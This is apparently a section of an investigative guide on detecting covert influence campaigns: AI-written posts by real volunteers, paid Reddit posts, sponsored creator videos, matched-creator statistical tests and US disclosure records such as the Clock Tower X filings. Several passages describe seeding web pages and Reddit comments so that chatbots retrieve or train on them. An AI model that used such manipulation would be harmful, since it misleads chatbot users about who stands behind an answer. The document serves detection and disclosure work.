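Coordinated campaigns are hardest to detect when their members are real people. An organiser sends an instruction through an app, a language model writes a different post for each user in that user's style, and the user approves and posts it. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this cyborg propaganda. The paper cites reporting on LogiVote, a platform that writes individual comments for people to post from their own accounts and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Until 2022, an older app, Act.IL, organised supporters of Israel to amplify political messages.

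These accounts have real histories and real friends, so checks for fake profiles find nothing. Other traces can survive the rewording:

- **Meaning.** The posts make the same claim, perhaps with the same statistic or the same mistake.
- **Timing.** People who answer one push notification tend to post within minutes of each other.
- **Spread.** A topic normally travels between people who follow each other, whereas an instruction reaches strangers all at once.
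- **The hub.** The organiser needs an app, a website and a way to recruit volunteers, and these leave domain records, app store listings and payments.

Kunst and colleagues propose several of these signals but give no detection rates. The closest test is the campaign in which each Telegram channel made the claim in its own voice. The meaning detector found that campaign easily at four posts a day but poorly at one. A volunteer who posts one scripted message a week among holiday photos would be even harder to find. Timing alone isn't much better, because breaking news also makes thousands of people post at once.

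The hub is therefore the most promising place to look. Kunst and colleagues suggest auditing the pages and apps through which hubs recruit volunteers. If someone monitoring the hub can get its instructions, either from a participant or by signing up where the terms allow it, they can count the posts that make the requested claim in the hour before and the hour after each instruction goes out. A jump that recurs after several instructions, with no news event to explain it, would be strong evidence of coordination.

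The participants may believe every word they post. Kunst and colleagues take seriously the argument that such tools help ordinary people to be heard, much as a union does for workers, but reject it for the commercial hubs because participants can't see who gives the instructions and who pays. For a monitor, a campaign with sincere participants is still covert if readers can't see that one organiser is behind the posts.

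Kunst and colleagues also warn that such posts could end up in training data and bias later models. That is possible, but they cite poisoning experiments in which researchers put the text directly into the training data. They cite no case in which a hub's posts ended up there.

### Comments on websites

The table of accounts works badly for comments on ordinary websites, because each site has its own commenters and many sites let anyone comment under a new name. A monitor should instead compare the text of the comments, using the same near-duplicate and embedding searches that find copied articles.

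It can start by extracting the comments from archived pages and listing the rare names in them, such as those of products, clinics or candidates. Then it can check how often each name appeared in comments a year earlier, and on what kinds of pages. If a little-known clinic suddenly turns up under articles about gardening, football and car repair, that is suspicious even if no two comments share a sentence, though recent news coverage of the clinic would be a more ordinary explanation. Because so few comments make it into a training corpus, a campaign that relies on them has to post a lot, which makes it easier to detect with this kind of search.

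Site owners can often see a commenter's email and network address. Companies that filter spam or host comments for many sites can see the same sender across all of them, so they can find coordinated comments much more easily than an outsider can.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which the operators had ChatGPT write replies to other people's posts on Substack, a newsletter platform. They typically used the replies to ask readers to follow their own channel. They posted all the replies from one account, so anyone who noticed the account could list them without statistical analysis.

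### Paid posts on Reddit

Reddit is attractive to anyone who wants to influence chatbots. OpenAI and Google's parent company both pay for access to its forums, and it is among the sources chatbots cite most often, according to *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle.

The clearest report of planted posts comes from the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs. They told 404 Media that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts (*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). Jacobs's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* describes how one account asks a vague question that people like to argue about, and other accounts work a brand into the discussion. The accounts have ordinary-looking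 histories, and some belong to real people who get money or other rewards for taking part.

The standard method can be adapted to find pairs of accounts in which one asks a question and the other answers by naming a brand. It then uses a table with a row for each account and a column for each combination of brand and thread. If one account asks the question and the same second account names the brand in five different forums, chance is a poor explanation, whereas two accounts that both praise a peptide may simply like it. The time between question and answer and the phrasing of the questions are also useful traces.

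Reddit has made coordinated accounts harder to find by letting users hide their posting history. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* reports that moderators saw bot farms use the feature to avoid detection. The posts still appear in their threads, so a monitor that archives whole forums as they grow can reconstruct the histories.

Reddit's own figures cover spam in general. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, the company says it blocks 23 million spam views a day, catches about 25,000 posts and comments, and revokes close to two million fake votes. It uses language models to look for signs of coordination from the moment someone creates an account. Engadget reports that users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous three months, but Social Media Today describes the 20% as a fall from a year earlier. None of these figures show how many paid posts get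 through or how many honest users the system blocks.

Moderators have resorted to blunt rules. The moderators of r/biohackers, for example, confined discussion of peptides and hormone therapy to weekly threads. Jacobs quotes one of them as saying that much of the work has become pattern recognition, and that moderators risk punishing people who mean no harm.

EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that another forum, about business software, banned promotional posts in June. The moderators of r/jewelry warned members about disguised marketing after a jewellery retailer advertised for a "Reddit strategy manager". The advert shows that the retailer was interested in Reddit, but not that it posted anything covertly.

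All these methods need several posts to compare, but one post may be enough to influence a chatbot that retrieves web pages. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes Cornell research in which a single planted comment could influence the answers to a group of related questions. To catch such a comment, a monitor has to start from the chatbot's answer and check the threads it cites.

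### What only platforms and AI companies can see

Platforms can also run the standard method on their records of logins and devices. Two accounts that regularly log in from the same phone probably have the same operator, though they may belong to a couple or a small office. Reddit can see who voted for a post, while outsiders see only the score. But these records help less against paid volunteers, who use their own phones and home connections and whose payments may bypass the platform.

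An AI company can also see the prompts that produced a post, which readers cannot. In August 2026, OpenAI reported banning a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for English comments, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian.

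The prompts also connected activities that looked separate. One user wrote promotional posts for the institute and also wrote for a German-language Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. Comparing the texts would probably not have revealed this link. Another user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

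Much of the other evidence was public, but few people had a reason to look for it before the prompts pointed to the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One article called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

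The logs didn't show who wrote the website's articles, because OpenAI's models had not written them. OpenAI also could not determine how the users in Russia were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. OpenAI doesn't claim that the campaign was meant to influence AI models. The campaign's posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

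### Threat reports by AI companies

Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, argues that AI companies should regularly publish reports like this one, as social media companies already do. AI companies can see activity that platforms and governments may miss, and their reports give journalists and researchers leads and a public record. This case supports her argument. After OpenAI shared its information, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and found that the operators had tried to place fake papers by invented authors on academic hosting sites. Those papers may matter more for corpus seeding than the social media posts, because developers value academic text. However, Meta's finding doesn't show that the operators intended the papers to enter training data.

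The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's report. Brandt notes that its statement carried no person's name and didn't address UNICEF's denial of the partnership claimed on the institute's website. At least three current and former experts at her organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, appeared on the site without having heard of it.

Routine reporting would still cover only part of the problem. A company sees only the use of its own models, and nobody keeps central logs when a campaign runs an open model on its own computers. Companies also publish only the cases they notice and choose to disclose, so the number of published cases is a poor measure of how common such campaigns are. Outsiders can check the copied articles, but they must trust OpenAI about the prompts and the Russian origin of the accounts. Searching prompts more thoroughly would also expose the conversations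 of innocent people.

Reports would be more useful to monitors if they always listed the domains, public accounts and dates involved, with a sample of the texts. A researcher could then search for the same material in web crawls and training corpora without seeing any private conversations.

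## Tracing paid creator posts to a common sponsor

Seeded creator content is posts or videos by real creators whom a sponsor has paid or briefed to spread its message. The methods that find coordinated accounts mostly fail on it because the creators are real people with long histories who put the message in their own words. These methods also mostly fail on volunteers who post an app's scripted comments, but payment leaves traces that volunteering doesn't, such as contracts, invoices and links that count clicks.

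In 2024, US prosecutors alleged that two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT had secretly financed Tenet Media, a company that hired well-known right-wing commentators. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic argued, according to Columbia Journalism Review, that states can use established influencers instead of bots and paid trolls, because some will take large sums without asking questions. Software that looks for AI-generated video doesn't help identify these paid posts. The Next Web points out that a real person reading an AI-written script triggers none of YouTube's checks.

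### Build American AI

Build American AI is a US nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, a political committee funded largely by people and companies in the AI industry. In May 2026, WIRED reported that the nonprofit had paid for a two-part social media campaign. In the first part, according to The Insider, a Russian-language news site that summarised the report, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. In the second, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video presenting China's technological progress as a threat to Americans.

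The offers came with sample lines. In one, the speaker says they just found out that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, and that if it succeeds, it might get their and their children's personal data and take jobs that should be in the US. The speaker then declares support for Team USA.

A post from the first part, published on 1 April by a creator with 1.4 million Instagram followers, carried an advertising label but did not name the sponsor. The Insider later found that someone had edited the text to name Build American AI as a partner. A monitor who saved only the later version would have recorded a properly attributed advertisement, so it is important to save a dated copy of each post as soon as the monitor finds it.

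WIRED learned of the campaign from an employee of SM4, one of the marketing agencies, and from several popular influencers who had received offers. It did not learn of the campaign from patterns in the posts.

Leading the Future says it has the support of executives at OpenAI, Palantir, Perplexity and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or the nonprofit Build American AI, and had given them no money or other support. Palantir also denied funding them, and WIRED could not get comments from Perplexity or Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's denial is consistent with the public record, because its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave to Leading the Future as individuals. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the committee had passed $500,000 to Build American AI by the end of 2025. But the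 nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell whose money paid for a particular video.

IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes the campaign as an effort to influence public opinion of AI. None of this reporting contains evidence that the sponsor wanted the videos to reach training data, so on this evidence the campaign is a case of seeded creator content but not of corpus seeding.

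### How a video becomes training text

A video can reach a training corpus whether or not its sponsor intended it to, but someone has to turn its words into text first. Captions are the best documented route. The Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, includes a collection of YouTube subtitles, which Proof News traced in 2024 to 173,536 videos. Anyone with a copy of the collection can search it for a particular sentence, but it is too old to contain any recent campaign, so it shows only that the route exists.

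Developers can also transcribe the audio themselves. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Outsiders can't check which videos these were. Much less public evidence exists about TikTok and Instagram, where most of the campaigns below took place.

Viewers also repost videos and quote them in forums. A quotation on an open forum has to get through the same steps as any other comment, so it is probably unlikely to be included in training data. A reposted video still needs captions or a transcript, and a viewer who summarises it may drop the sponsor's wording or argue against it.

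Articles about a video are the easiest route to check because they are ordinary web pages. A sponsor may pay for the article as well as the video. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) describes campaigns in which more than 80 influencers, mostly on X, linked to articles that generally favoured the AI industry. One site, Trending Politics, had filed four of its five promoted articles as sponsored. These articles probably matter more to a training corpus than the posts do, because they are plain text on open pages. But the influencers' agency pays per click or sign-up, which suggests that its clients wanted human readers.

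### Matching transcripts to a brief

To trace a set of videos, a monitor first transcribes everything the suspected creators published over several months, including videos on other subjects, to learn what they normally talk about. The monitor also adds captions and on-screen text to the transcript, because speech recognition misses them and often misspells names. For example, speech recognition would have missed the whole message of a TikTok video examined by Indicator, a publication about online deception. A woman's story of her husband's affair appeared as text over apparently silent scenes of home life, and the caption named the app that had supposedly exposed him.

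If the monitor has a brief, it can break it into separate points. The sample lines for Build American AI contain four:

1. China is trying to overtake the US in AI.
2. It could get Americans' personal data.
3. It could take American jobs.
4. The speaker supports Team USA.

A program then uses cosine similarity between embeddings to find the sentence in each transcript that is closest in meaning to each point. Someone has to read the matches, because "China will take our jobs" and "China won't take our jobs" have similar embeddings.

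The order of the points provides further evidence. Four points form six pairs, so a video that makes them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 has five of its six pairs in the same order as the brief. Almost anyone would name the threat first and end with the slogan, which leaves only points 2 and 3 to swap. Half of all speakers would then match the brief exactly by chance, compared with one in 24 if they arranged all four points at random. The monitor should therefore check how often unpaid creators use the same order.

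All four points are also common in American politics. A wrong statistic or an odd comparison that appears in both the brief and the videos is much better evidence, just as a rare link is better evidence than a popular one.

Posting dates can separate a briefed message from a long-held opinion. If creators start making a claim a few days after a brief goes out and stop when the contract ends, the brief is a likely cause. If they have made the claim for years, the sponsor may have hired people who already agreed with it. Paid creators usually have days to deliver a video, so comparing posting times by the minute, which works for automated accounts, is of little use.

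A monitor who doesn't have the brief can look for sentences that recur across creators and reconstruct the script from them. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes how Semafor and Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made videos, did this for about a dozen YouTube channels that mostly attacked Democratic politicians. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", and five opened and closed their videos with the same words. This is weaker evidence of a common sponsor than it looks, because the scripts appeared to be at least partly AI-written, and a language model may give the same stock phrases to unconnected users.

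Other evidence of a common sponsor was stronger. Ten of the channels used the same piece of music, and a host who had attacked Donald Trump on one channel reappeared on a pro-Trump channel. Riddance found two of the hosts advertising as spokespeople for hire. One told Semafor that he didn't know who was paying him but that the broker was "Casgains", a name used by the entrepreneur Caleb Chan. Semafor also found a Casgains-branded dashboard that tracked several of the channels and labelled them "anti-Dem".

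Chan replied that his company, Virelox, was an independent publisher that accepted no paid political sponsorship, and he denied any link to the pro-Trump channel. Tani concluded that the apparent motive was advertising revenue. A shared script can thus lead investigators to a common operator even when no political sponsor is behind it.

### Labels and tracking links

Sponsorship labels are quick to check, but many paid posts don't have them. *Turning Trust to Transactions* (Sun, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined two million YouTube videos for affiliate links, which earn the creator a commission. Of 139,900 English-language videos with such links, 54% had no written disclosure and only 12% clearly met the US standard. The study did not check spoken disclosures, so some creators may have told their viewers aloud. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that 17.7% of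 influencers' posts with no sponsorship declaration were sponsored.

Software can help search for labels. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) reports that simple rules reliably find explicit signs such as "#ad" or a coupon code but struggle with vaguer wording. Machine learning models handle context better, but their output generally doesn't include a reason for flagging a post. A monitor that might name a creator publicly needs a reason it can show to others, so it should treat the model's output as a list of posts to read.

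Tracking links can be much more informative. An agency that pays per click has to know which creator sent each visitor, so it gives each creator a different link. Sun and colleagues had a browser click on links and record every address it passed through before the final page. A classifier trained on these redirects reached an F1 score of 93–96%, a measure that accounts for both missed links and false alarms. Methods that looked only for patterns in the web address scored 18–23%, largely because creators often use shortened links.

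Model Republic, which is connected to the AI watchdog The Midas Project, traced the 80 influencers it investigated in a similar way. Their shortened links usually passed through the domain mycreator.studio, which added a code for the creator and the campaign. Many of the final addresses contained the tag "urban_legend", which matches the name of Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. The company's archived web code from 2023 included terms for paying creators for clicks and other actions. Together, these findings are strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns. The company declined to comment.

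It is much less clear who paid Urban Legend. One influencer labelled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI, but most posts disclosed nothing. Some of the promoted articles defended selling Nvidia chips to China, which helps Nvidia but also matches the Trump administration's position, so an article's subject doesn't identify the client. A monitor should count creator codes rather than posts, because an unpaid fan who copies a link also copies its code.

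A creator paid a flat fee, like the $5,000 offered for videos about China, doesn't need a tracking link, so anyone monitoring such campaigns depends more on advertising libraries, payment records and interviews.

### Advertising libraries, payments and interviews

TikTok's public library has one section for advertisements that the platform was paid to show and another for commercial posts that creators have disclosed, according to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026). Neither section contains undisclosed deals, but investigators can still use an ad library to see what a suspected sponsor was promoting and when. Transformer used Google and Meta data to estimate that Build American AI had spent $500,000 to $600,000 by early March 2026 on advertisements that collected sign-ups. The group used them to ask people to help the American AI industry beat China, so the theme was in use before WIRED reported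 on the offers made to TikTok creators.

Payment records worked best in an investigation of US political campaigns. *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, a New York Times report from August 2026 in The Philadelphia Inquirer, compared influencers' posts with campaign finance filings. Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California had paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each. One of them, Josh Greene, a left-wing influencer with nearly 800,000 followers, received $21,500. The money went from the campaign through a digital agency, a second company and Greene's own agency before reaching him.

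Reporters could follow that chain because California, unlike the federal government, makes campaigns report payments to subcontractors. In federal filings, one congressional candidate listed a $300 payment to Greene as "staff salary", although the candidate told the Times that Greene was not an employee. Greene had also posted in support of Senator Ed Markey. The filings showed no payment for those posts, but a committee backing Markey confirmed that it had paid Greene $3,500 through his agency. A monitor should therefore search for creators and their agencies by name instead of relying on how a filing describes the work. It should not treat an empty search as proof that nobody paid.

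Greene said he takes money only from candidates he would support anyway. He disclosed payment on three posts about Steyer and said those were the only ones the campaign had hired him to make. Payment for some posts therefore doesn't prove that a creator was paid for every post about the same candidate.

Creators who turned down an offer are often the best people to interview, because they may have the brief without having signed a confidentiality clause. A marketing agency offered to pay Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan, for videos about rising costs. She asked who was paying and learned it was Majority Forward, a Democratic group that doesn't disclose its donors. The agency told her by email that posts would carry no paid partnership label and would not mention the group. Majority Forward said that the wording in the emails explained federal election rules, and that it had followed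 those rules in full.

An interviewer should ask whether the creator knows of others who received the same offer, and should request the original email or contract, since a copied passage is easy to alter. Investigators should archive everything before contacting anyone. An influencer's post for another California candidate disappeared after the Times asked about it, and Virelox took its website down within days of Semafor's questions.

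### Mass-produced "organic" videos

Some campaigns hire many little-known people instead of a few popular influencers. Marketers call the resulting posts user-generated content, and they are meant to look like unpaid recommendations. Indicator examined more than half a dozen such campaigns, which together had received over two billion views in about a year. One campaign promoted Tea, a dating safety app for women, through at least a dozen TikTok accounts that existed only for that purpose. Over about eight months, one account posted nearly 300 videos in which a woman repeatedly announced that she would leave her unfaithful husband "tomorrow". Indicator matched her to the online portfolio of a professional creator. Tea did not respond to Indicator's questions.

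Political campaigns use the same method. The Times found at least 87 people registered with SideShift, a marketplace for such work, who had posted in support of one of three Democratic candidates. One woman promoted Steyer in California, then complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan" on another account and later discussed prices in Wisconsin on a third. Corporate records placed her in Missouri. SideShift said it advises creators to follow the disclosure rules and called for clearer laws. Semafor obtained a brief that Steyer's campaign had shared with influencers, listing the issues it wanted them to raise.

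These campaigns are easier to detect than the one for Build American AI. New accounts that cover a single subject stand out, as do accounts that show the same face with different life stories. An established lifestyle creator who makes one video about China among hundreds about her family shows neither sign. A leak, a payment record or a comparison with similar creators is more likely to reveal her deal.

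### What a platform can add

A platform can use correctly labelled posts to find unlabelled ones. If five creators disclose a partnership with the same app, the platform can infer the sponsor's talking points from their transcripts and search for other posts that make the same points in the same weeks. TikTok told Indicator that it may add a missing label, keep a post out of its main feed or ban the account.

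Platforms that run a marketplace for brands and creators may also have records of invitations, briefs, deadlines and payments. They can compare these with the published posts and list the deals whose posts had no label. The records may also include creators whom a brand considered but didn't hire. These creators make a good comparison group because the brand thought them suitable. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) suggests that outside researchers combine data on links between creators, brands and political organisations with the platform's own labels and moderation records.

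A platform may also see that several channels send their advertising income to one account. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) says that after an earlier Semafor report named 13 channels, YouTube closed them and seven related ones for breaking its spam rules. YouTube could have found the other seven through payment records, although similar scripts might have been enough to identify them.

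But a platform's rules can discourage creators from labeling paid posts. TikTok bans paid political posts, so a creator who labels one risks having it removed. An influencer who promoted the California candidate Katie Porter told the Times that he and her campaign had agreed to disclose the payment in the comments for this reason. In seven cases, the Times found such disclosures only in a hidden section for potentially offensive comments.

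### A test with matched creators

Transcripts also allow a statistical test that needs neither a brief nor a payment record. Suppose a monitor follows 200 creators at one talent agency. In a normal week, four of them would raise the theme that China might overtake the US in AI, but this week 18 do. If the creators act independently, the number who raise the theme roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, so the chance of 18 or more is

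P(X ≥ 18) = 1 − Σ e^(−4) 4^k / k! ≈ 0.00000025,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 17. That is about 2.5 in 10 million.

This is the chance of seeing such a result in a normal week when each creator chooses the subject separately, not the chance that the creators are innocent. If a Chinese company releases an impressive model on Monday, many creators will discuss it by Friday without being paid. If the news raises the expected number from 4 to 16, the chance of 18 or more becomes about 34%, and the result is no longer surprising.

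To repair the test, the monitor needs to know how the news affected what similar creators posted. For each of the 200, it picks a comparison creator from another agency who uses the same platform and language, covers similar subjects, has an audience of similar size and posts about as often. The two should also have previously mentioned China and AI at similar rates. The monitor should choose the pairs before looking at that week's posts, or it may unconsciously pick people who stayed silent.

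The table shows two possible results. In both, 18 of the agency's creators raise the theme.

| Who raised the theme | News explains the rise | News does not explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Both creators in the pair | 4 pairs | 1 pair |
| Only the agency's creator | 14 | 17 |
| Only the comparison creator | 11 | 2 |
| Neither | 171 | 180 |

Only the pairs in which one creator raised the theme and the other didn't can show a difference. If the agency has no influence, each of these pairs is like a coin toss. In the first result, the agency's creators account for 14 of 25 such pairs, and a fair coin would do at least that well 34% of the time. In the second, they account for 17 of 19, and the chance is

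(171 + 19 + 1) / 2^19 ≈ 0.0004,

or about 4 in 10,000. This is far less dramatic than 2.5 in 10 million, but it is much better evidence, because the comparison creators saw the same news.

Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. Sun and colleagues balanced their samples by video category and channel size and found that clear disclosure was 45 percentage points more common in videos from YouTube's shopping programme, which labels products automatically, than in other affiliate videos. They don't claim that the programme caused the gap, and creators who join it may already have been more careful. Creators at one agency may also know each other and copy a colleague's popular video. If they do, the pairs aren't independent and the test overstates the evidence. The monitor can check for this by running the same comparison on 50 earlier weeks. If gaps as large as 17 to 2 are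 common in those weeks, this one is weak evidence of a common sponsor.

The comparison creators might also have taken the sponsor's money, which would hide a campaign but not cause a false alarm. A more common mistake is to test too many themes. A monitor that checks 100 themes every week for a year makes 5,200 comparisons, and about two would look as striking as 17 to 2 by chance. The monitor should therefore use the first result only to choose a theme, then test that theme on later videos. If the gap appears again, the monitor should interview the creators who raised the theme and their colleagues at the agency who didn't, some of whom may have refused the same offer.

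## Disclosure laws and the records they produce

Disclosure laws can supply some of the facts an interview would, such as a client's name, a contract or a sum of money, even when the creator won't talk. But each law covers only certain sponsors, messages or channels. As of late 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have a general rule against publishing content for AI systems, or a general duty to declare it. A company may fill its own website with pages written for chatbots without telling anyone. When the purpose of such content does appear in a public record, it is usually because an agency had to file its contract for some other reason.

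### Foreign agents in the United States

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) produces the most detailed records. It applies to people and companies that do political work, public relations or similar work in the United States for a foreign government, party, company or person. The U.S. Department of Justice's registration form also covers organisations that a foreign government indirectly controls or largely finances, so a government can't avoid the Act just by paying through an advertising agency. An agent must register within ten days of taking on the client, and before starting work. It then has to file:

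- **Contracts.** The agent files every written agreement with the client, including later changes, or a description of an oral one.
- **Staff forms.** Each employee who works for the client files a short form, except for secretarial and clerical staff. The instructions appear on Clock Tower X's *Short Form Registration Statement* (2026), which a graphic designer filed.
- **Informational materials.** The agent files a copy of what it publishes for the client within 48 hours. The material must carry a conspicuous label that names the agent and the client.
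- **Accounts.** Every six months, the agent reports what it received and spent.

The department publishes these records on a free website. Even the staff forms can help a monitor. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) found that 14 of the 18 team members at Clock Tower X, a contractor for Israel, worked for one Republican consultancy, Convergence Media.

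FARA exempts ordinary commercial work, and many lobbyists for foreign companies can register under a less demanding law instead. FARA also doesn't cover people who work entirely abroad, as the Pravda network's operators seem to. A domestic group such as Build American AI doesn't have to file under FARA unless it acts for a foreign client.

Deliberate violations of FARA can bring up to five years in prison, but prosecution has become less likely. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to the newsletter *Checkmate goes global*. Her directive left civil enforcement in place. A public relations firm that secretly builds websites for a foreign ministry now has less reason to register, so finding no registration is weaker evidence than it used to be that a site has no foreign client.

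### The Clock Tower X contracts

Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, owns Clock Tower X. The firm works for Israel through the German branch of Havas, a French advertising group. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026), a small outlet's AI-assisted article, dates the first contract to 8 September 2025. Clock Tower X registered on 18 September, the last day the Act allowed.

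Responsible Statecraft reported that the contract promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Neither the company nor any Israeli official has formally defined "GPT framing", according to IBTimes UK's *Israel Pays Trump's Ex-Campaign Chief $46.5M to Shape What ChatGPT Says*. The phrase clearly shows an intention to influence chatbot answers, but it could refer to training, retrieval or both. Scott Stouffer, founder of Market Brew, which helped build the sites, described retrieval. He told Axios that one can't persuade AI systems directly, only organise information so that they are more likely to retrieve it.

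The websites were a small part of the work described. Shaw (2025) reports in *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* that the firm also promised at least 100 videos, graphics and other items a month, 5,000 variants of them, and 50 million paid impressions. Israel was to pay $1.5 million a month for four months, for a total of $6 million.

Later reports give much larger sums. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* and Responsible Statecraft's *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push* both describe a single contract worth $46.5 million. The filings and the reporting on them suggest a total built up in stages:

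| Date | What the record contains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | First contract, four monthly payments | $6 million |
| 26 December 2025 | New terms: $6 million plus a $3 million advertising budget | $9 million |
| May 2026 | Money received so far, as reported by The Intercept | Over $15 million |
| 7 June 2026 | Seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, April to October | $31.5 million |

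In *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, Poulson reads the December filing as raising the contract from $6 million to $9 million. But receipts of over $15 million fit better if the $9 million was added to the first $6 million. Adding the $31.5 million in Clock Tower X's *Exhibit AB* (2026) then gives exactly $46.5 million, so the reported figure is probably the sum of three agreements, and some of it was still due when Clock Tower X filed the last one.

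The records don't give a separate price for the websites, and the $46.5 million figure is not a measure of Israel's spending on influencing chatbots. The June exhibit labels all seven payments "Digital Advertising" and doesn't mention AI. Of the first $15 million, The Intercept traced $6 million to SparkFire, a company that sends Americans AI-written text messages, and almost $5 million to a firm paid for media placement, polling, consulting and advertising. Neither payment appears from its description to have been for websites.

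The number of sites also depends on when someone counted. Axios reported nine websites. Poulson found nine brands in the filings, but one, Allies for Peace, was a video channel, which leaves eight websites. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* later listed 11, including the new sites Compassion Pulse, Cognitura and Truth About Iran. A monitor can keep such a list current using the informational materials. The U.S. Department of Justice lists 38 such filings from Clock Tower X between 29 May and 2 August 2026.

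These filings can appear quickly. Allyvia's *A Strategic Power Move* (2026), an article about a planned American nuclear plant in Israel, is dated 4 February, and the department received a copy that day. The same filing contained at least two other articles, so counting filings understates the number of articles. It also contains the articles' full text, which a monitor can use to search for copies elsewhere. In one article, however, the site's menus are printed over the paragraphs, so the live page is a safer source for the wording.

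### Who sees the disclosure

Parscale told the Washington Examiner that his firm's filings explicitly disclose the sites and activities and show its commitment to transparency. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said the work corrects false claims by Iran. He considers it ethical to make sure that AI systems have accurate information. 404 Media reported that the Hanover Institute defends its unsigned reports similarly, telling readers that the footer and the public register name the party responsible.

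Clock Tower X has disclosed far more than most campaigns in this field. Its sites carry a footer naming the firm and Israel, and its contract states the AI work. But registering with the Justice Department doesn't inform chatbot users. The Intercept points out that they would have to ask for sources, click through to the site and scroll to the bottom to see the footer. Craig Holman of the advocacy group Public Citizen doesn't consider this normal lobbying. He told the Washington Examiner that he had never heard of a lobbying interest manipulating search results.

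A test by Drop Site News supports part of this criticism. Perplexity answered "Yes" when asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, and listed Allyvia as its top source. Drop Site also asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, another of the sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli sponsorship, while Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot did not. So a footer disclosure can reach users through retrieval, but only with some chatbots. Naming Paxpoint in the question probably also made the sponsor easier to notice than it would be with an ordinary question about Gaza. When Axios and the Washington Examiner ran their own tests, the chatbots didn't cite the sites.

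A disclosure in a footer is even less useful in training, because text extraction tends to remove footers and anyone who copies the article can leave the footer out. A disclosure in the first sentence would survive much more often, but the Act requires only a conspicuous statement.

FARA records can also omit the names of important participants. Responsible Statecraft found that Targeted Communications Global, another contractor for Israel, had reported payments of $500,000 and $250,000 to an unnamed "U.S.-based consulting firm". The same contractor bought advertisements in the Daily Caller, a conservative news site. The site said it hadn't known it was dealing with Israel, because the buyer appeared only as LAPAM, the Hebrew acronym of the government's advertising agency. Monitors should therefore search for agency names and acronyms as well as countries.

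### Paid endorsements and elections in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, sets the main rules for domestic sponsors. Under its endorsement guides, creators must clearly disclose a payment or other connection that would affect how people judge their recommendation. On social media, the disclosure should be hard to miss. Advertisers and their agencies can also be liable.

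The FTC's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including AI-written ones. It also bans a company from presenting a site it controls as an independent source of reviews of products like its own. This second ban probably comes closest to covering commercial seeding, because a fake review site is an obvious way to get a chatbot to recommend a product. It applies whether the site is written for people or machines, as long as it misleads consumers. Companies that knowingly break the rule face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

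Neither set of rules creates a register of paid deals, so a monitor can see the label on a post but can't look up the deals behind unlabelled ones. Because the FTC regulates commerce, a paid video supporting a candidate, or about the threat from Chinese AI, generally falls outside its rules.

Election law leaves large gaps in the disclosure of payments to creators. Federal rules require a disclaimer on ads that a campaign pays to place on someone else's website or platform, but they don't clearly require one when a campaign pays a creator to post on her own account. The campaign must report its spending, but not what its agencies then pay creators. California requires campaigns to report those payments too. Since 2024, it has also required anyone a campaign committee pays to post about a candidate or ballot measure to disclose in the post that they were paid. A nonprofit that talks about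 an issue and avoids elections may not have to report anything about the creators it pays.

### Advertising and sanctions rules in the European Union

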